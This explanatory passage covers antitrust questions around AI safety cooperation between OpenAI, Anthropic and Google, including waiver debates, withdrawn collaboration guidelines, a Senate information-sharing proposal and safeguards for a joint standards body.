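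OpenAI says its safety talks with Anthropic and Google need no antitrust waiver, while Amodei has asked for a narrow one. Both could be right, because the talks seem to be about safety cooperation rather than a joint slowdown. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, also thinks real safety work needs no exemption. But Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* warns that the 2014 statement may not cover agreements about the pace of development or release timing.

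Uncertainty about antitrust law may discourage even lawful cooperation between developers. The US government withdrew its general guidelines on collaboration among competitors in 2024 and did not replace them. The free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) complained about this when it asked for guidance on AI safety. A proposal from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would protect the sharing of information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to steal data, but it is unclear whether it would also protect an agreement on the speed of development.

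Joint standards need safeguards even when they are legal. ProMarket suggested that the Justice Department could review such plans in advance and make sure a coalition's practices do not become barriers for other firms. Safeguards for the standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan could include publishing its tests, giving smaller developers a vote and accepting other methods that work equally well.
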